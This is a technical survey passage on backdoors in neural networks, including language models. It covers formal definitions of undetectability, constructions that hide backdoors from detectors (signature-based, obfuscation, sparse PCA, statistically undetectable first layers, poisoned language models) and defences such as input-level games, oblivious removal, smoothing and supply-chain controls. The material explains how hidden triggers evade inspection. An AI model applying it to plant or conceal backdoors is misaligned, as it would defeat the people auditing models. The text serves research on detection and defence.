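The definition of undetectability compares the honest training procedure with the attacker's. Training uses random numbers, for example to set the starting weights, so each procedure can produce many different models, some more probable than others. Suppose somebody tosses a coin, runs the honest procedure on heads and the attacker's on tails, and gives the resulting model to a detector. The detector is also given a description of both procedures, but not the result of the toss or the attacker's secret. The backdoor is undetectable if no detector can identify which procedure was used noticeably more often than by guessing.

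A detector's advantage is the share of backdoored models it flags minus the share of honest models it flags. The advantage is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for one that guesses at random or flags every model.

Definitions of undetectability differ in what the detector can access. Black-box undetectability assumes the detector can only send inputs to the model and look at the outputs, while white-box undetectability assumes it can read the model's full description, including every weight.

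Computational and statistical undetectability also differ in how long the detector can run. Computational undetectability covers only efficient detectors, whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size, and it always relies on the assumption that some mathematical problem is hard to solve. Statistical undetectability covers all detectors, however long they run, and needs no such assumption because it compares the probabilities directly.

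The measure for the statistical kind is the total variation distance, which equals the largest advantage that any detector can have:

$$d_{\text{TV}}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_x |P(x) - Q(x)|$$

Here $P(x)$ and $Q(x)$ are the probabilities that honest training and the attacker's procedure, respectively, produce the model $x$. Suppose a model consists of a single weight, which can be low, medium or high. Honest training produces these values with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%, and the attacker's procedure with probabilities of 20%, 50% and 30%. The distance is $\tfrac{1}{2}(0.05 + 0 + 0.05) = 0.05$. The best detector flags every model with a high weight, which includes 30% of the backdoored models and 25% of the honest ones. If half of all models were backdoored, it would be right 52.5% of the time.

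### The first proofs

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, introduced the black-box and white-box definitions and proved that backdoors of both kinds exist. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it reverse the model's decision on any application by making a tiny change, such as altering the last digits of the amount requested.

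The black-box theorem applies to any classifier. It assumes that secure digital signatures exist, which are codes that only the holder of a key can produce but anyone can check. A trainer can then make a backdoored version of the classifier so that nobody without the key can efficiently find even one input on which it disagrees with the original. No feasible amount of testing would therefore reveal the backdoor. Seeing some triggered inputs doesn't help anyone without the key make new ones. This guarantee doesn't hold against a defender who can read the weights, because the network has to contain the part that checks the signature.

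The white-box theorems apply to two much narrower families of network. Both have a single hidden layer, whose incoming weights are random numbers that training never changes. In one family, called random Fourier features, the hidden layer computes cosines:

$$h(x) = \operatorname{sign}\big(w \cdot \cos(2\pi(Gx + b))\big)$$

The matrix $G$ and the constants $b$ are random, and training sets only $w$. The other family uses the more common ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. In both cases, the attacker runs the prescribed training algorithm on the prescribed data and cheats only in choosing the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no efficient detector can distinguish the backdoored networks from honestly trained ones, even if it also has the training data.

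For the cosine networks, the proof assumes that a problem called continuous learning with errors (CLWE) is hard. The task is to distinguish points scattered in a round cloud from points that lie in thin parallel layers, when the direction of the layers is secret. The layers would be easy to see in two dimensions, but detecting them in many dimensions is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points) that cryptographers have long believed to be hard.

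For the ReLU networks, the assumption concerns sparse principal component analysis (sparse PCA). Here the task is to decide which of two distributions a set of points came from:

$$\mathcal{N}(0, I_d) \quad \text{or} \quad \mathcal{N}(0, I_d + \theta v v^\top)$$

In the first, the points vary equally in all $d$ directions. In the second, they have extra variance $\theta$ along a secret direction $v$ that involves only a few coordinates. If $\theta$ is large, the direction of greatest variance reveals $v$, as in the spectral signatures method. If $\theta$ is small enough, random variation in other directions hides $v$, and a detector might have to try every set of coordinates. There are more than $10^{57}$ ways to choose 30 coordinates out of 1,000. The belief that no efficient shortcut exists rests on another conjecture, that it is hard to find a hidden group of fully connected points in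 a large random network (the planted clique problem).

Goldwasser and colleagues point out that spectral detectors must fail on these backdoors unless they can solve the underlying hard problems. They think backdoors made by poisoning the training data probably don't meet this strict standard of undetectability, since spectral signatures can find many of them. An attacker who controls the random numbers can therefore hide a backdoor better than one who controls only the data.

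The theorems also limit what anyone can certify about a network's robustness. Suppose a training algorithm always produced classifiers that no small change to the input could fool. If an attacker could backdoor this algorithm undetectably, a small change to any input could fool the resulting classifier, and no efficient test could distinguish that classifier from the robust ones.

The cosine backdoor is easy to build with standard numerical software, as Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) showed in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*. Their backdoored model was 68.8% accurate, compared with 68.4% for a clean one. The real key reversed 87% of its predictions, or 99.8% after the researchers adjusted one parameter, while a fake key reversed about half. The backdoored model's weights and outputs did not differ significantly from a clean model's in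 six statistical tests.

These tests are weak evidence that the backdoor is hard to find. Collins and colleagues ran them on pairs of clean models to check that they were sensitive enough, and again found no differences. That shows the tests rarely raise false alarms, but not that they would detect a real backdoor. None of the tests involved trying to recover the secret direction. CLWE is also hard only when the problem is large enough, and the inputs had at most 128 numbers, of which the key changed at most 40. The researchers warn that they have no evidence that these sizes are secure.

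### Networks that honest developers also scramble

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extended white-box undetectability to networks of any depth and any training method, provided that the honest developer obfuscates each network before releasing it. Obfuscating a network means rewriting it so that it does the same thing but is very hard to understand.

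The theorem requires a strong form of obfuscation called indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs of the same size give the same output on every input, nobody can efficiently tell which of them an obfuscated program came from. It also assumes one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Under these assumptions, a dishonest developer can backdoor any network that goes through the obfuscation step, and no efficient detector can distinguish the result from an honest network that went through the same step. As with the signature backdoor, triggered inputs don't reveal how to make more. Kalavasis and colleagues also describe a version for language models, which relies on hiding messages in ordinary-looking text.

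Kalavasis and colleagues argue that companies have good reasons to obfuscate their models, such as protecting trade secrets and private training data. But the theorem only helps an attacker if honest companies do obfuscate theirs. If honest companies release ordinary weights, a buyer can reject a network because it is obfuscated. The paper describes its constructions as purely theoretical and leaves practical versions to future research.

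### Ordinary image classifiers

In May 2026, two groups tried to achieve white-box undetectability in the kinds of image classifier that people use. Trained weights, unlike random ones, follow no known distribution, so both groups lacked a description of models without backdoors to compare the backdoored ones with.

Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, compare backdoored models with reference models without a backdoor, which they make by adding a little random noise to some of the weights in a trained classifier's final layers. The backdoored models have the same noise plus a small component along secret sparse directions, so telling the two apart becomes a sparse PCA problem. If sparse PCA is hard, the advantage of any efficient detector tends to zero as the layers get wider. The theorem does not give the rate, and the advantage may shrink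 more slowly than cryptographers usually require.

Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) object in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* that the noisy models used as the reference are no longer a distribution of naturally occurring models. Choudhary and colleagues had anticipated this objection, reasoning that whether a model has a backdoor depends only on what it does. The noise is too small to change the classifier's answers, so the noisy models are as clean as the original, and flagging them is a mistake. No efficient detector can tell the backdoored models from the noisy ones, so any that catches the backdoored models must also wrongly flag noisy ones.

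The reply is valid, but it counts errors on models that a buyer may never encounter. Suppose a detector recognises the added noise and flags every model that has it. It would flag all the backdoored models and all the noisy reference models, so its advantage in the theorem would be zero. But if honest sellers don't add such noise, it would be an excellent detector in practice. The theorem doesn't rule out such a detector, because it doesn't compare backdoored models with the ones that honest sellers release. The noisy models also behaved only approximately like the originals, agreeing with them on 97.2% to almost 100% of images, depending on the network and dataset.

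The experiments reveal a simpler difference between the two groups. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10, averaged over ten runs.

| Network | Accuracy of noisy reference | Accuracy of backdoored model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 80.0% | 74.1% | 99.5% |
| ResNet-18 | 86.8% | 78.3% | 93.5% |
| Vision Transformer | 97.5% | 97.3% | 99.6% |

A detector could therefore just measure accuracy. For ResNet-18, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.6 points across the reference models and 4.3 across the backdoored ones. If accuracy follows a bell curve in both groups, flagging every model below 85% would catch about 94% of the backdoored models and almost none of the reference models. The theorem allows its detector to use labelled images, so it permits this test. The result is consistent with the theorem, which describes what happens as the layers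 become very wide, but it shows that this ResNet-18 is far from that limit. The Vision Transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, lost much less accuracy, so the test would be less reliable for that model. As with the final-layer attacks, a buyer also has to know what accuracy to expect.

Choudhary and colleagues also ran three existing detectors, which search for a trigger. Their average advantage was 0.12, which is compatible with pure guessing because the researchers ignored the sign of each difference and compared only ten models of each kind at a time. A detector that flagged 30% of models at random would score about 0.16 on average. The existing detectors failed, but a much simpler test could find a difference in accuracy that they missed.

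Any network that can tell ships from trucks must have a direction in its activations that separates them. Eggen and colleagues strengthen such a direction so that a trigger can push a picture of a ship across the boundary. They conjecture, but do not prove, that no practical test can distinguish the strengthened direction from the many strong directions that ordinary training produces.

The attack often worked well on standard networks. In a ResNet-18, the trigger caused 93% of ship images to be classified as trucks, compared with 33% in the same network without the backdoor, while overall accuracy fell from 94% to 91%. In a Vision Transformer that classifies blood cells, the trigger worked 89% of the time with the backdoor and never without it, and accuracy stayed at 99%. Neural Cleanse, a widely used detector that searches for small triggers, missed the backdoor in all 16 combinations of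 network, dataset and class pair.

The conjecture is harder to defend than the 2022 theorems because the direction is not random. Eggen and colleagues acknowledge that a well-informed detector could estimate it, and they do not know how strong the change can be before it becomes detectable. They also assume that the defender cannot train clean models for comparison, which is reasonable for a small customer but not for a large company or a government laboratory. Several detectors that read weights rely on such models.

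### Statistical undetectability in deep networks

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, proved in July 2026 that some backdoors in deep networks are almost undetectable even with unlimited computing power. Their theorem applies to networks that meet three constraints:

- The first layer multiplies the input by a matrix $A$ of random bell-curve numbers, which training never changes. It compresses $n$ input numbers into a much smaller number $m$.
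- The remaining layers, together written $g$, roughly preserve distances. They cannot move two nearby points very far apart or two distant points very close together.
- The inputs are whole numbers in a limited range, such as the brightness of pixels.

Such a network computes $M(x) = g(Ax)$. The theorem shows that any efficient procedure for training such networks has a dishonest version that also outputs a secret $z$, a list of changes to the input. The total variation distance between the distributions of honest and backdoored networks, including all their weights, is of order $\sqrt{m/n}$, up to logarithmic factors, so the backdoor is harder to detect when the first layer compresses more.

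The secret $z$ is a list of +1s and −1s that the first layer almost cancels, so that $Az \approx 0$. Adding it to an input therefore barely affects the output:

$$M(x + z) = g(Ax + Az) \approx g(Ax) = M(x)$$

An honest matrix almost certainly has such a $z$ too, because it compresses so many possible inputs into so little space. The honest trainer doesn't know what it is, and finding it is too hard. A detector with unlimited computing power could find a suitable $z$ by trying every possibility, but it would find one in the honest networks too, so the extra power hardly helps.

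A small statistical difference remains. Suppose $n = 10{,}000$ and $m = 100$, so that $\sqrt{m/n} = 0.1$, and a detector adds up the squares of all one million numbers in $A$. For an honest matrix, the total averages 1,000,000, with a standard deviation of about 1,414. For a backdoored matrix, the average is about 100 lower, because each row has almost no component along $z$. The best threshold flags about 51.4% of backdoored matrices and 48.6% of honest ones, an advantage of 0.028. Bogdanov and colleagues proved that this simple test is close to the best possible, since its advantage is also of order $\sqrt{m/n}$.

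An advantage this small is useless for testing one model but could matter across many. If a customer bought 1,000 such networks from one trainer, each with a fresh matrix, and averaged the totals, the gap between honest and dishonest trainers would grow to 2.2 standard deviations. The best threshold would then catch about 87% of dishonest trainers and wrongly accuse 13% of honest ones. To prevent such accumulation, cryptographers usually require an advantage to shrink faster than any inverse power of the problem's size, and this advantage does not meet that requirement.

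### What the secret is worth

In the theorem of Bogdanov and colleagues, the owner of $z$ can produce two different inputs with nearly the same output but, unlike the attacker in the stop-sign example, cannot make the network give an answer of their choice. The theorem focuses on such pairs because the later layers are constrained to preserve distances. Two inputs can therefore have nearly equal outputs only if the first layer has already brought them close together, and cryptographers have shown that finding such inputs for a random matrix is hard. The same constraint would hinder a backdoor that needs a tiny change to have a large effect.

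Such pairs of inputs could do harm in a system that compares outputs to decide whether two items match. But in the theorem $z$ changes each input number by only 1, which for a photograph is one step of brightness per pixel, and most people would want a network to treat such similar pictures alike. In their demonstration on pictures of clothing, the researchers made the change large enough to see. They also suggest that a trainer could use the secret harmlessly, to prove that a model is theirs by showing a pair of inputs that nobody else could have found.

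To measure how much a secret is worth, Bogdanov and colleagues define the backdoor strength:

$$\text{strength} = \frac{\text{smallest output difference an efficient outsider can find}}{\text{largest output difference between } x \text{ and } x + z}$$

If an outsider's best pair of inputs differs by 1 in the output, and the owner's pairs never differ by more than 0.001, the strength is 1,000. At a strength of one or less, an outsider can do at least as well as the owner. The theorem guarantees a strength of order

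$$\frac{2^{n/m}}{\sqrt{nm} \cdot \beta}$$

up to logarithmic factors, where $\beta$ measures how much the later layers distort distances. In the example with 10,000 inputs, the guarantee is about $10^{27}/\beta$, leaving out constants. The distortion can be large, since each layer with the common "leaky ReLU" function at its default setting may contribute a factor of 100, but a network would need more than a dozen such layers to use up the guarantee.

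The first white-box backdoor gave its owner no advantage by this kind of measure. Bogdanov and colleagues note that the 2022 cosine backdoor has a strength below one, because people without the key can efficiently find more effective changes to the input than the key provides. If a bank used such a network, anyone could manipulate its decisions. Goldwasser and colleagues had proved that the backdoor was hidden and that it worked, but had not analysed what an outsider could do without the key.

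The practical attacks also differ in how much the backdoor adds to what a trigger can do in a clean network. In tests by Eggen and colleagues, one trigger for making a Vision Transformer classify cars as trucks worked 95% of the time in the backdoored model and 91% of the time in the clean one, so the backdoor added only about 4 percentage points. In the ResNet-18 of Choudhary and colleagues, the trigger worked 93.5% of the time with the backdoor and 1.8% without it. Even this comparison favours the owner more than backdoor strength would, because it tests the owner's trigger on a clean network, while an outsider with the backdoored network's weights could design a new trigger for that network.

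The networks in the July theorem also differ from those in common use. Most image classifiers train their first layer and compress information in later layers, down to ten numbers for a task with ten classes. The second constraint forbids this compression, so the clothing demonstration used a network that outputs a longer description of each picture, with a separate classifier on top. The combination was about 89% accurate, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models, so a network can meet the constraints and still learn something useful.

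The theorem guarantees almost nothing for a network as small as the one in the demonstration. Its first layer compresses 784 pixels into 256 numbers, so $\sqrt{m/n}$ is 0.57, which would allow a fairly good detector. The formula for the guaranteed strength gives about 0.02 even before dividing by $\beta$. Both figures leave out constants, and the researchers have not yet calculated the exact distance for networks of a particular size.

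In separate tests on a single layer, knowing the secret gave a far greater advantage than the theorem predicts. The layer compressed 100 numbers into 10, 20 or 30. The owner's change altered the output by less than $10^{-9}$, while the smallest difference found by three standard search algorithms was between 0.03 and 0.13. Bogdanov and colleagues acknowledge that backdoors this strong are no longer statistically undetectable. They think it plausible that no efficient detector could find them, but have not proved it.

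### If the assumptions fail

All these results assume that some mathematical problem is hard, but a wrong assumption would affect each differently. An efficient solution to CLWE would make the cosine backdoor detectable, and an efficient solution to sparse PCA would expose the ReLU backdoor and the one in trained classifiers. The backdoor of Bogdanov and colleagues would remain just as hard to detect, because the distance between the two distributions doesn't depend on any assumption. However, its owner would lose their advantage, since outsiders could find the same pairs of inputs.

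Lattice problems are among the better-tested assumptions, because the cryptographic standards designed to resist quantum computers also depend on them. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack, found with the model Claude Mythos Preview, that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. Weaknesses in one scheme need not affect the theorems. The black-box theorem of Goldwasser and colleagues holds as long as some secure signature scheme exists, so an attacker could use a different one.

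Even if every assumption holds, the proofs apply only when a defender inspects a model to decide whether it has a backdoor. They leave open whether a defender could disable the backdoor without detecting it, or notice when someone uses it. For example, the owner of the cosine backdoor adds the same secret change to every input, and Collins and colleagues point out that this repetition might show up in an operator's logs.

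## Defences that work without identifying the backdoored model

A defender who cannot tell whether a model has a backdoor can still try to detect triggers in its inputs, or treat every model in a way that would disable any backdoor. A buyer can also ask for evidence of how the model was made.

Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, proved under cryptographic assumptions that a defence that does extra computation after seeing the input can be stronger than any fixed model published in advance. Their theorem is about adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool a model that nobody has tampered with, but the operator of a backdoored model can also do extra computation after seeing the input.

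### A game about one input

In *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2025) describe a game in which a defender judges a single input. The game uses a fixed class of functions that output 0 or 1, such as all decision trees up to a certain size. The attacker knows the defender's method in advance.

1. The attacker chooses an honest function $f$ from the class and a distribution $D$ of inputs.
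2. Chance picks the trigger $x^*$ from $D$.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from the same class. It must disagree with $f$ on $x^*$, but may disagree on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of all inputs drawn from $D$.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives $f$ with a new random input, or $f^*$ with the trigger.
5. The defender accepts or rejects the input.

The defender can read the full description of the function they receive and run it on random inputs from $D$, but a defender who receives $f^*$ never sees $f$. The defender wins by accepting an ordinary input or rejecting the trigger. They also win automatically if the coin selects the backdoored function but the attacker couldn't find one that obeys the rules. Guessing wins half the games. Christiano and colleagues call a class defendable, for a given $\varepsilon$ and level of confidence, if some method wins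 with at least that probability against every attacker.

### How flexible the functions are

When computing power is unlimited, the defender's chances depend almost entirely on how flexible the class is. The usual measure of flexibility is the VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way.

Suppose a bank approves a loan whenever the applicant's income is above some threshold, and the class contains every such rule. Any single applicant can be approved by one threshold and refused by another. With two applicants, no threshold approves the poorer and refuses the richer, so the VC dimension is 1. If the bank could instead approve any range of incomes, all four combinations of approval and refusal would be possible for two applicants. But any range that includes the poorest and richest of three applicants also includes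 the one in the middle, so the VC dimension is 2.

An inflexible class limits which backdoors the attacker can insert. To reverse the decision on one applicant, the attacker must move the threshold past that person's income, which also reverses the decision on everyone in between. If $\varepsilon$ is 1%, the attacker can do this only when the trigger is among the 1% of applicants just above the threshold or the 1% just below it. A randomly chosen trigger is in this group at most 2% of the time, and the coin selects the backdoored function only half the time. A defender who accepts every input therefore wins at least 99% of games.

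The other extreme is the class of all tables of answers to 1,000 equally likely inputs, which has a VC dimension of 1,000. The attacker can start with a random table and change only the answer for the trigger, which is 0.1% of the inputs. The altered table looks as random as the original, so the defender can only guess.

For a class with VC dimension $d$, Christiano and colleagues proved that the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning lies between

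$$\max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\; 1 - 15 d \varepsilon\right) \quad \text{and} \quad \max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\; 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}(d-1)\varepsilon\right)$$

The defender almost always wins if $\varepsilon$, the fraction of answers the backdoor may change, is much smaller than $1/d$, where $d$ is the VC dimension. For example, if $d$ is one million and the backdoor may change only one answer in a billion, the defender can win at least 98.5% of games. If the backdoor may change one answer in a million, the attacker can limit the defender to winning about 50% of games.

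Rare triggers are therefore easier to catch in this game, even though rare poison is harder to find in training data, because the defender already has the suspicious input and only has to decide whether the function's answer to it fits the rest of its behaviour. The defender runs the function on a small random sample of inputs, learns a new function from the answers, and uses it to predict the answer for the suspicious input. The sample is small enough to have at least an 80% chance of containing no altered answers. The defender repeats this with new samples and rejects the input if most of the predictions disagree with the original function's answer.

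### Defenders with limited computing power

For a general class, the learning step in this method takes exponential time. The step is fast if the class is efficiently PAC ("probably approximately correct") learnable, meaning that a fast algorithm can usually find a nearly correct function from random labelled examples. An efficient defence is therefore possible for such classes if $\varepsilon$ is small enough.

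Defence can also be easier than learning. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about an input and gives an answer at the end of each path. If all inputs are equally likely, only one in $2^k$ follows any given path with $k$ different questions. If a backdoor changes very few answers, its trigger must follow a long path in either the honest tree or the backdoored one. A random trigger is unlikely to follow a long path in the honest tree, so the long path is probably in the backdoored one. The defender can therefore count the questions and reject inputs that follow long paths. For trees with up to 100 paths and a confidence of 95%, the cutoff is 11 questions. This works if the backdoor changes fewer than one answer in four million, and it takes no longer than running the tree once.

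Christiano and colleagues call such a defence "mechanistic" because it uses the way the function reached its answer. They hope to find more of them, but Thomas Read built a logical formula that shows one difficulty. The formula has a backdoor that changes the answer to a single input. On random inputs, each step of the formula still receives each possible combination of signals at least one time in eight, so a monitor that checked each step for unusual signals would not detect the trigger. An anomaly detector that checked a network's activations one by one could fail in the same way.

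Christiano and colleagues proved that no efficient defence works for all Boolean circuits of polynomial size, which are networks of logic gates that can represent practically any fast program. Like the theorem on obfuscated networks by Kalavasis and colleagues, the proof assumes that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. In the proof, the original function is an obfuscated program whose outputs look random, and the backdoored version reverses a single output. No efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing, although one with unlimited computing power would almost always succeed because the change is so small.

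Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary training is unlikely to produce this construction, but a trained network could still be hard to understand in a less formal sense. They also note that a defender with the secret key used to build the honest function could easily recognise the trigger, so knowing how a model was made can make an otherwise impossible defence easy.

### Triggers that the attacker chooses

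The guarantees depend on the trigger being chosen at random after the attacker has chosen the honest function. For example, suppose the class contains the functions that output 1 on exactly one input and 0 on all others. An attacker who knew the trigger in advance could choose an honest function that outputs 1 only on the trigger, and a backdoored one that outputs 1 only on some other random input. Whichever function the defender received, it would output 1 on a single random input and, almost always, 0 on the input they were given. The defender could only guess whether the function was backdoored, even though the class has a VC dimension of 1.

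The theorem covers inputs drawn at random, but attackers usually choose their own triggers. It applies to an attacker who needs the model to fail on whatever ordinary case turns up, such as a randomly assigned customer's application. A stop sign with a yellow sticker is not a random draw from traffic photographs, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the voting method will recognise it, although it might.

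### Removing a backdoor without looking for it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) presents methods that provably neutralise a backdoor, even an undetectable one, without establishing whether it exists. The paper compares this to washing one's hands without first checking for germs. The methods allow the attacker to choose both the suspect model and the input on which it should fail, but they require the defender to know something about the true relationship between inputs and labels, which the attacker cannot change.

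Suppose that house prices nearly follow a linear rule, with a fixed amount for each square metre, each room and so on. A user wants the price of one house, and the suspect model may have a backdoor for exactly that house. The defence works as follows:

1. Pick two random points on a straight line through the house in question. The method chooses them so that each point, taken by itself, is as random as an ordinary input.
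2. Ask the model for the price at both points.
3. Extend the straight line through these two prices to the house in question.
4. Repeat with new points and take the median of the results.

If the model gives 310,000 and 320,000 at distances of 1 and 2 from the house, the line through these values gives 300,000 for the house itself. The model is never run on that house, so its output there doesn't matter. This technique is called random self-reduction because it replaces a query on a particular input with queries on random ones. To influence the result, the attacker would have to corrupt the model's outputs on a large share of ordinary inputs, which the user would notice when testing its accuracy.

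The method needs no labelled data beyond that accuracy test, and the number of questions doesn't grow with the number of features. But the model must already be very accurate, because extending the line magnifies small errors. For a house with 100 features, the method can guarantee a price within 10,000 of the true one only if the model's prices are within 5 on most inputs. The attacker can also still choose where the answer falls within that 10,000 margin. An improved version magnifies errors somewhat less and prevents the attacker from shifting the average answer, but it needs trusted examples and assumes that any noise in the true labels is harmless.

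The same idea works for polynomials, but a polynomial of degree $d$ needs $d+1$ points on the line instead of two, and the errors grow much faster as the degree rises.

For some functions of yes-or-no inputs, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues can produce an entire clean model. If we write yes as +1 and no as −1, any such function is a weighted sum of products of its inputs. The majority vote of three inputs, for example, is

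$$\tfrac{1}{2}x_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}x_2 + \tfrac{1}{2}x_3 - \tfrac{1}{2}x_1x_2x_3$$

The method applies to "Fourier-heavy" functions, in which every weight is either zero or fairly large. It queries the suspect model to find which products have large weights, then estimates those weights from trusted data. For the majority vote, the theorem allows the suspect model to be wrong on at most 0.17% of inputs. Errors that rare can shift each weight by no more than 0.0035, which is far too little to hide a weight of one half or make a zero weight look large. The defender therefore finds the same list of products whatever the attacker did, and the new weights don't depend on the suspect model. The method covers shallow decision trees, among other functions, and for some of the functions it covers, it is believed to be much faster than training a new model.

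These theorems guarantee that the attacker did not choose the answer, but not that the answer is correct. They also require inputs to be spread evenly over all possible inputs. Their most serious limitation is that the true labels must have a known structure. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues proved that when the labels have no structure, cleaning a model by querying it takes about as much data as training a new one. *Backdoors in ML* (Alam and Saalmann, 2026), lecture notes from an MIT course, lists as an open question whether natural language has any useful structure of this kind.

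Randomized smoothing makes a weaker assumption, that the right answer seldom changes between very similar inputs. It adds random noise to the input many times and takes the model's most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the most common answer appears with probability $p$, the smoothed answer stays the same for every input within a distance of

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

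where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.9$, the distance is 0.64. Smoothing can therefore remove a backdoor whose trigger makes a smaller change than that. But it only questions the model about inputs near the suspicious one, and an attacker can corrupt that entire neighbourhood without noticeably reducing the model's overall accuracy. Random self-reduction avoids this problem by asking about inputs from the whole space.

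### What practical removal leaves behind

Methods for removing backdoors from ordinary networks have no such proofs. SEAM, a removal method from the TrojAI programme, also doesn't require the defender to know whether there is a backdoor. It retrains the model on clean inputs with random labels until the model loses both its ability to do its task and any backdoor, then retrains it on the task with a small set of correctly labelled examples.

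TrojAI measured removal by a "fidelity" score, calculated from the attack success rate $A$ and the accuracy on clean inputs $C$:

$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{A_{\text{before}} - A_{\text{after}}}{A_{\text{before}}} \times \frac{C_{\text{after}}}{C_{\text{before}}}$$

For models without a backdoor, only the second factor counts. On networks that read street signs, pruning weights scored 0.52. A method that compares each input's activations with those of 300 reference images, and corrects them if necessary, scored 0.97 in the programme's table and 0.94 in its text. The triggers still worked 7% of the time. This method learned its corrections from 288 sign-reading networks, half of which had backdoors with patch triggers, so the result is weak evidence of how it would handle unfamiliar attacks. In a separate test, the attack success rate rose from 18% to 29% when the reference images came from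 a different domain.

Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem because a defender cannot be certain that the backdoor is entirely gone. In *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense Through Re-Activation Attack*, Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024) found that existing removal methods can leave backdoors dormant in models.

### Controls on how a model is made

A buyer can also reduce the opportunities to insert a backdoor. Different controls stop attackers at different points in the supply chain, but each still requires the buyer to trust somebody.

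Data records are a defence against an attacker who controls some of the training data. If the developer records where each example came from and keeps a fingerprint of the file, others can check that nobody changed the file later, and can remove everything from a contributor who turns out to be malicious. The record doesn't show that the original data was clean, so the buyer must trust both the sources and whoever keeps the record. Reese and colleagues recommend careful data sourcing and checks on where models come from, but consider it impractical for any single organisation to vet all the outside data and models it uses.

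A trainer who can choose the random numbers used in training can plant a backdoor even with clean data and the right training program, as Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022. The remedy is fixed public randomness, meaning numbers from a source the trainer doesn't control. The trainer should commit to the data and the program before the numbers are published, because otherwise they could adjust either one to suit the numbers. The buyer has to trust the source and still needs a way to check that the trainer used its numbers.

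Reproducible training lets an independent party check a model by repeating the training with the same data, program and random numbers, then comparing the result with the model on offer. This guards against a dishonest trainer who alters the learning process or edits the weights afterwards. The independent party must also check the computation graph, because an architectural backdoor can leave the weights unchanged.

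Repeating the training to check a model's weights costs about as much as the original run. One auditor could do it for many buyers, but they would have to trust the auditor. Large training runs often don't produce identical weights when repeated, because the chips may add numbers in a different order, which can change the rounding. An auditor who allows for these small differences may also miss a backdoor that changes the weights only slightly.

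Cryptography may eventually make the repetition unnecessary. Alam and Saalmann describe a scheme in which an honest party supplies the random numbers and the trainer provides a short proof of having followed the agreed procedure. The buyer can check the proof without seeing any private data. These proofs are not yet practical because models are so large. They also can't show that the training data was clean, so they don't protect against poisoning.

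Signing a model's weights lets users detect whether an attacker has changed the finished model, for example on a file-sharing site, because any change invalidates the publisher's digital signature. The signature should cover the model's code and prompt templates too, because the attackers Düzgün found on Hugging Face had tampered with templates. Like a verified build, a signature doesn't protect users if the publisher is malicious or the model already had a backdoor when it was signed. If someone modifies the model and uploads it again, the original signature no longer applies, and a new one shows only who made the changes.

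If these controls let an attacker change only the labels of some training examples, the attacker also cannot use cryptography to hide the trigger rule. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that such an attacker cannot plant a rule that is easy to install but too hard for anyone else to work out. Training has to learn the rule from labelled examples, so a defender with as many labelled examples from the same distribution can learn it by running the same training.

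Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using triggers made of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under one rule, the number at a secret position had to be at least 512. With 10,000 triggered examples, the attackers' models told triggers from other inputs with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defenders' models with 85% to 93%. The other rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights, and accuracy was close to 50% for both sides. The attackers' models had memorised most of their training examples but could not recognise new triggers. Results were similar for three published attacks on language models, with 79% to 90% accuracy for the attackers and 80% to 88% for the defenders.

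The theorem doesn't cover an attacker who also tailors the poisoned inputs to a secret key. The defender still has to obtain labelled examples. Kaneko tried to collect them with an existing method that searches a backdoored model for likely triggers. This was enough to reconstruct rules that required up to eight phrases to appear together, but it usually failed for rules that required ten.

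## The order of moves between attacker and detector

A detector can perform very well or very badly depending on whether the attacker or the defender acts last. For example, DFBScanner caught every network with a patch backdoor designed to evade activation-based detectors, but very few when the attacker knew about DFBScanner and used a clean model's final layer. Researchers have seen defences against adversarial examples, which are inputs that fool ordinary models, fail in this way since at least 2017. Unlike attackers in that field, who nearly always act last, an attacker who hides a backdoor in a model often has to act first.

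### What happened with adversarial examples

By 2017 most attempts to make networks classify adversarial examples correctly had failed, so researchers tried to detect them instead. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors against three kinds of attacker: one who didn't know about the detector, one who knew everything about it, and one who knew how the defender had trained it but had no copy. The attacker who knew everything defeated all ten. Even against the attacker who didn't know about them, six were much less effective than their inventors believed, because Carlini and Wagner used a stronger attack than the inventors had.

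One detector flagged 98.5% of adversarial images of handwritten digits when the attacker didn't know about the detector. An attacker who did know about it evaded it every time, with changes to the image that were only about 10% larger.

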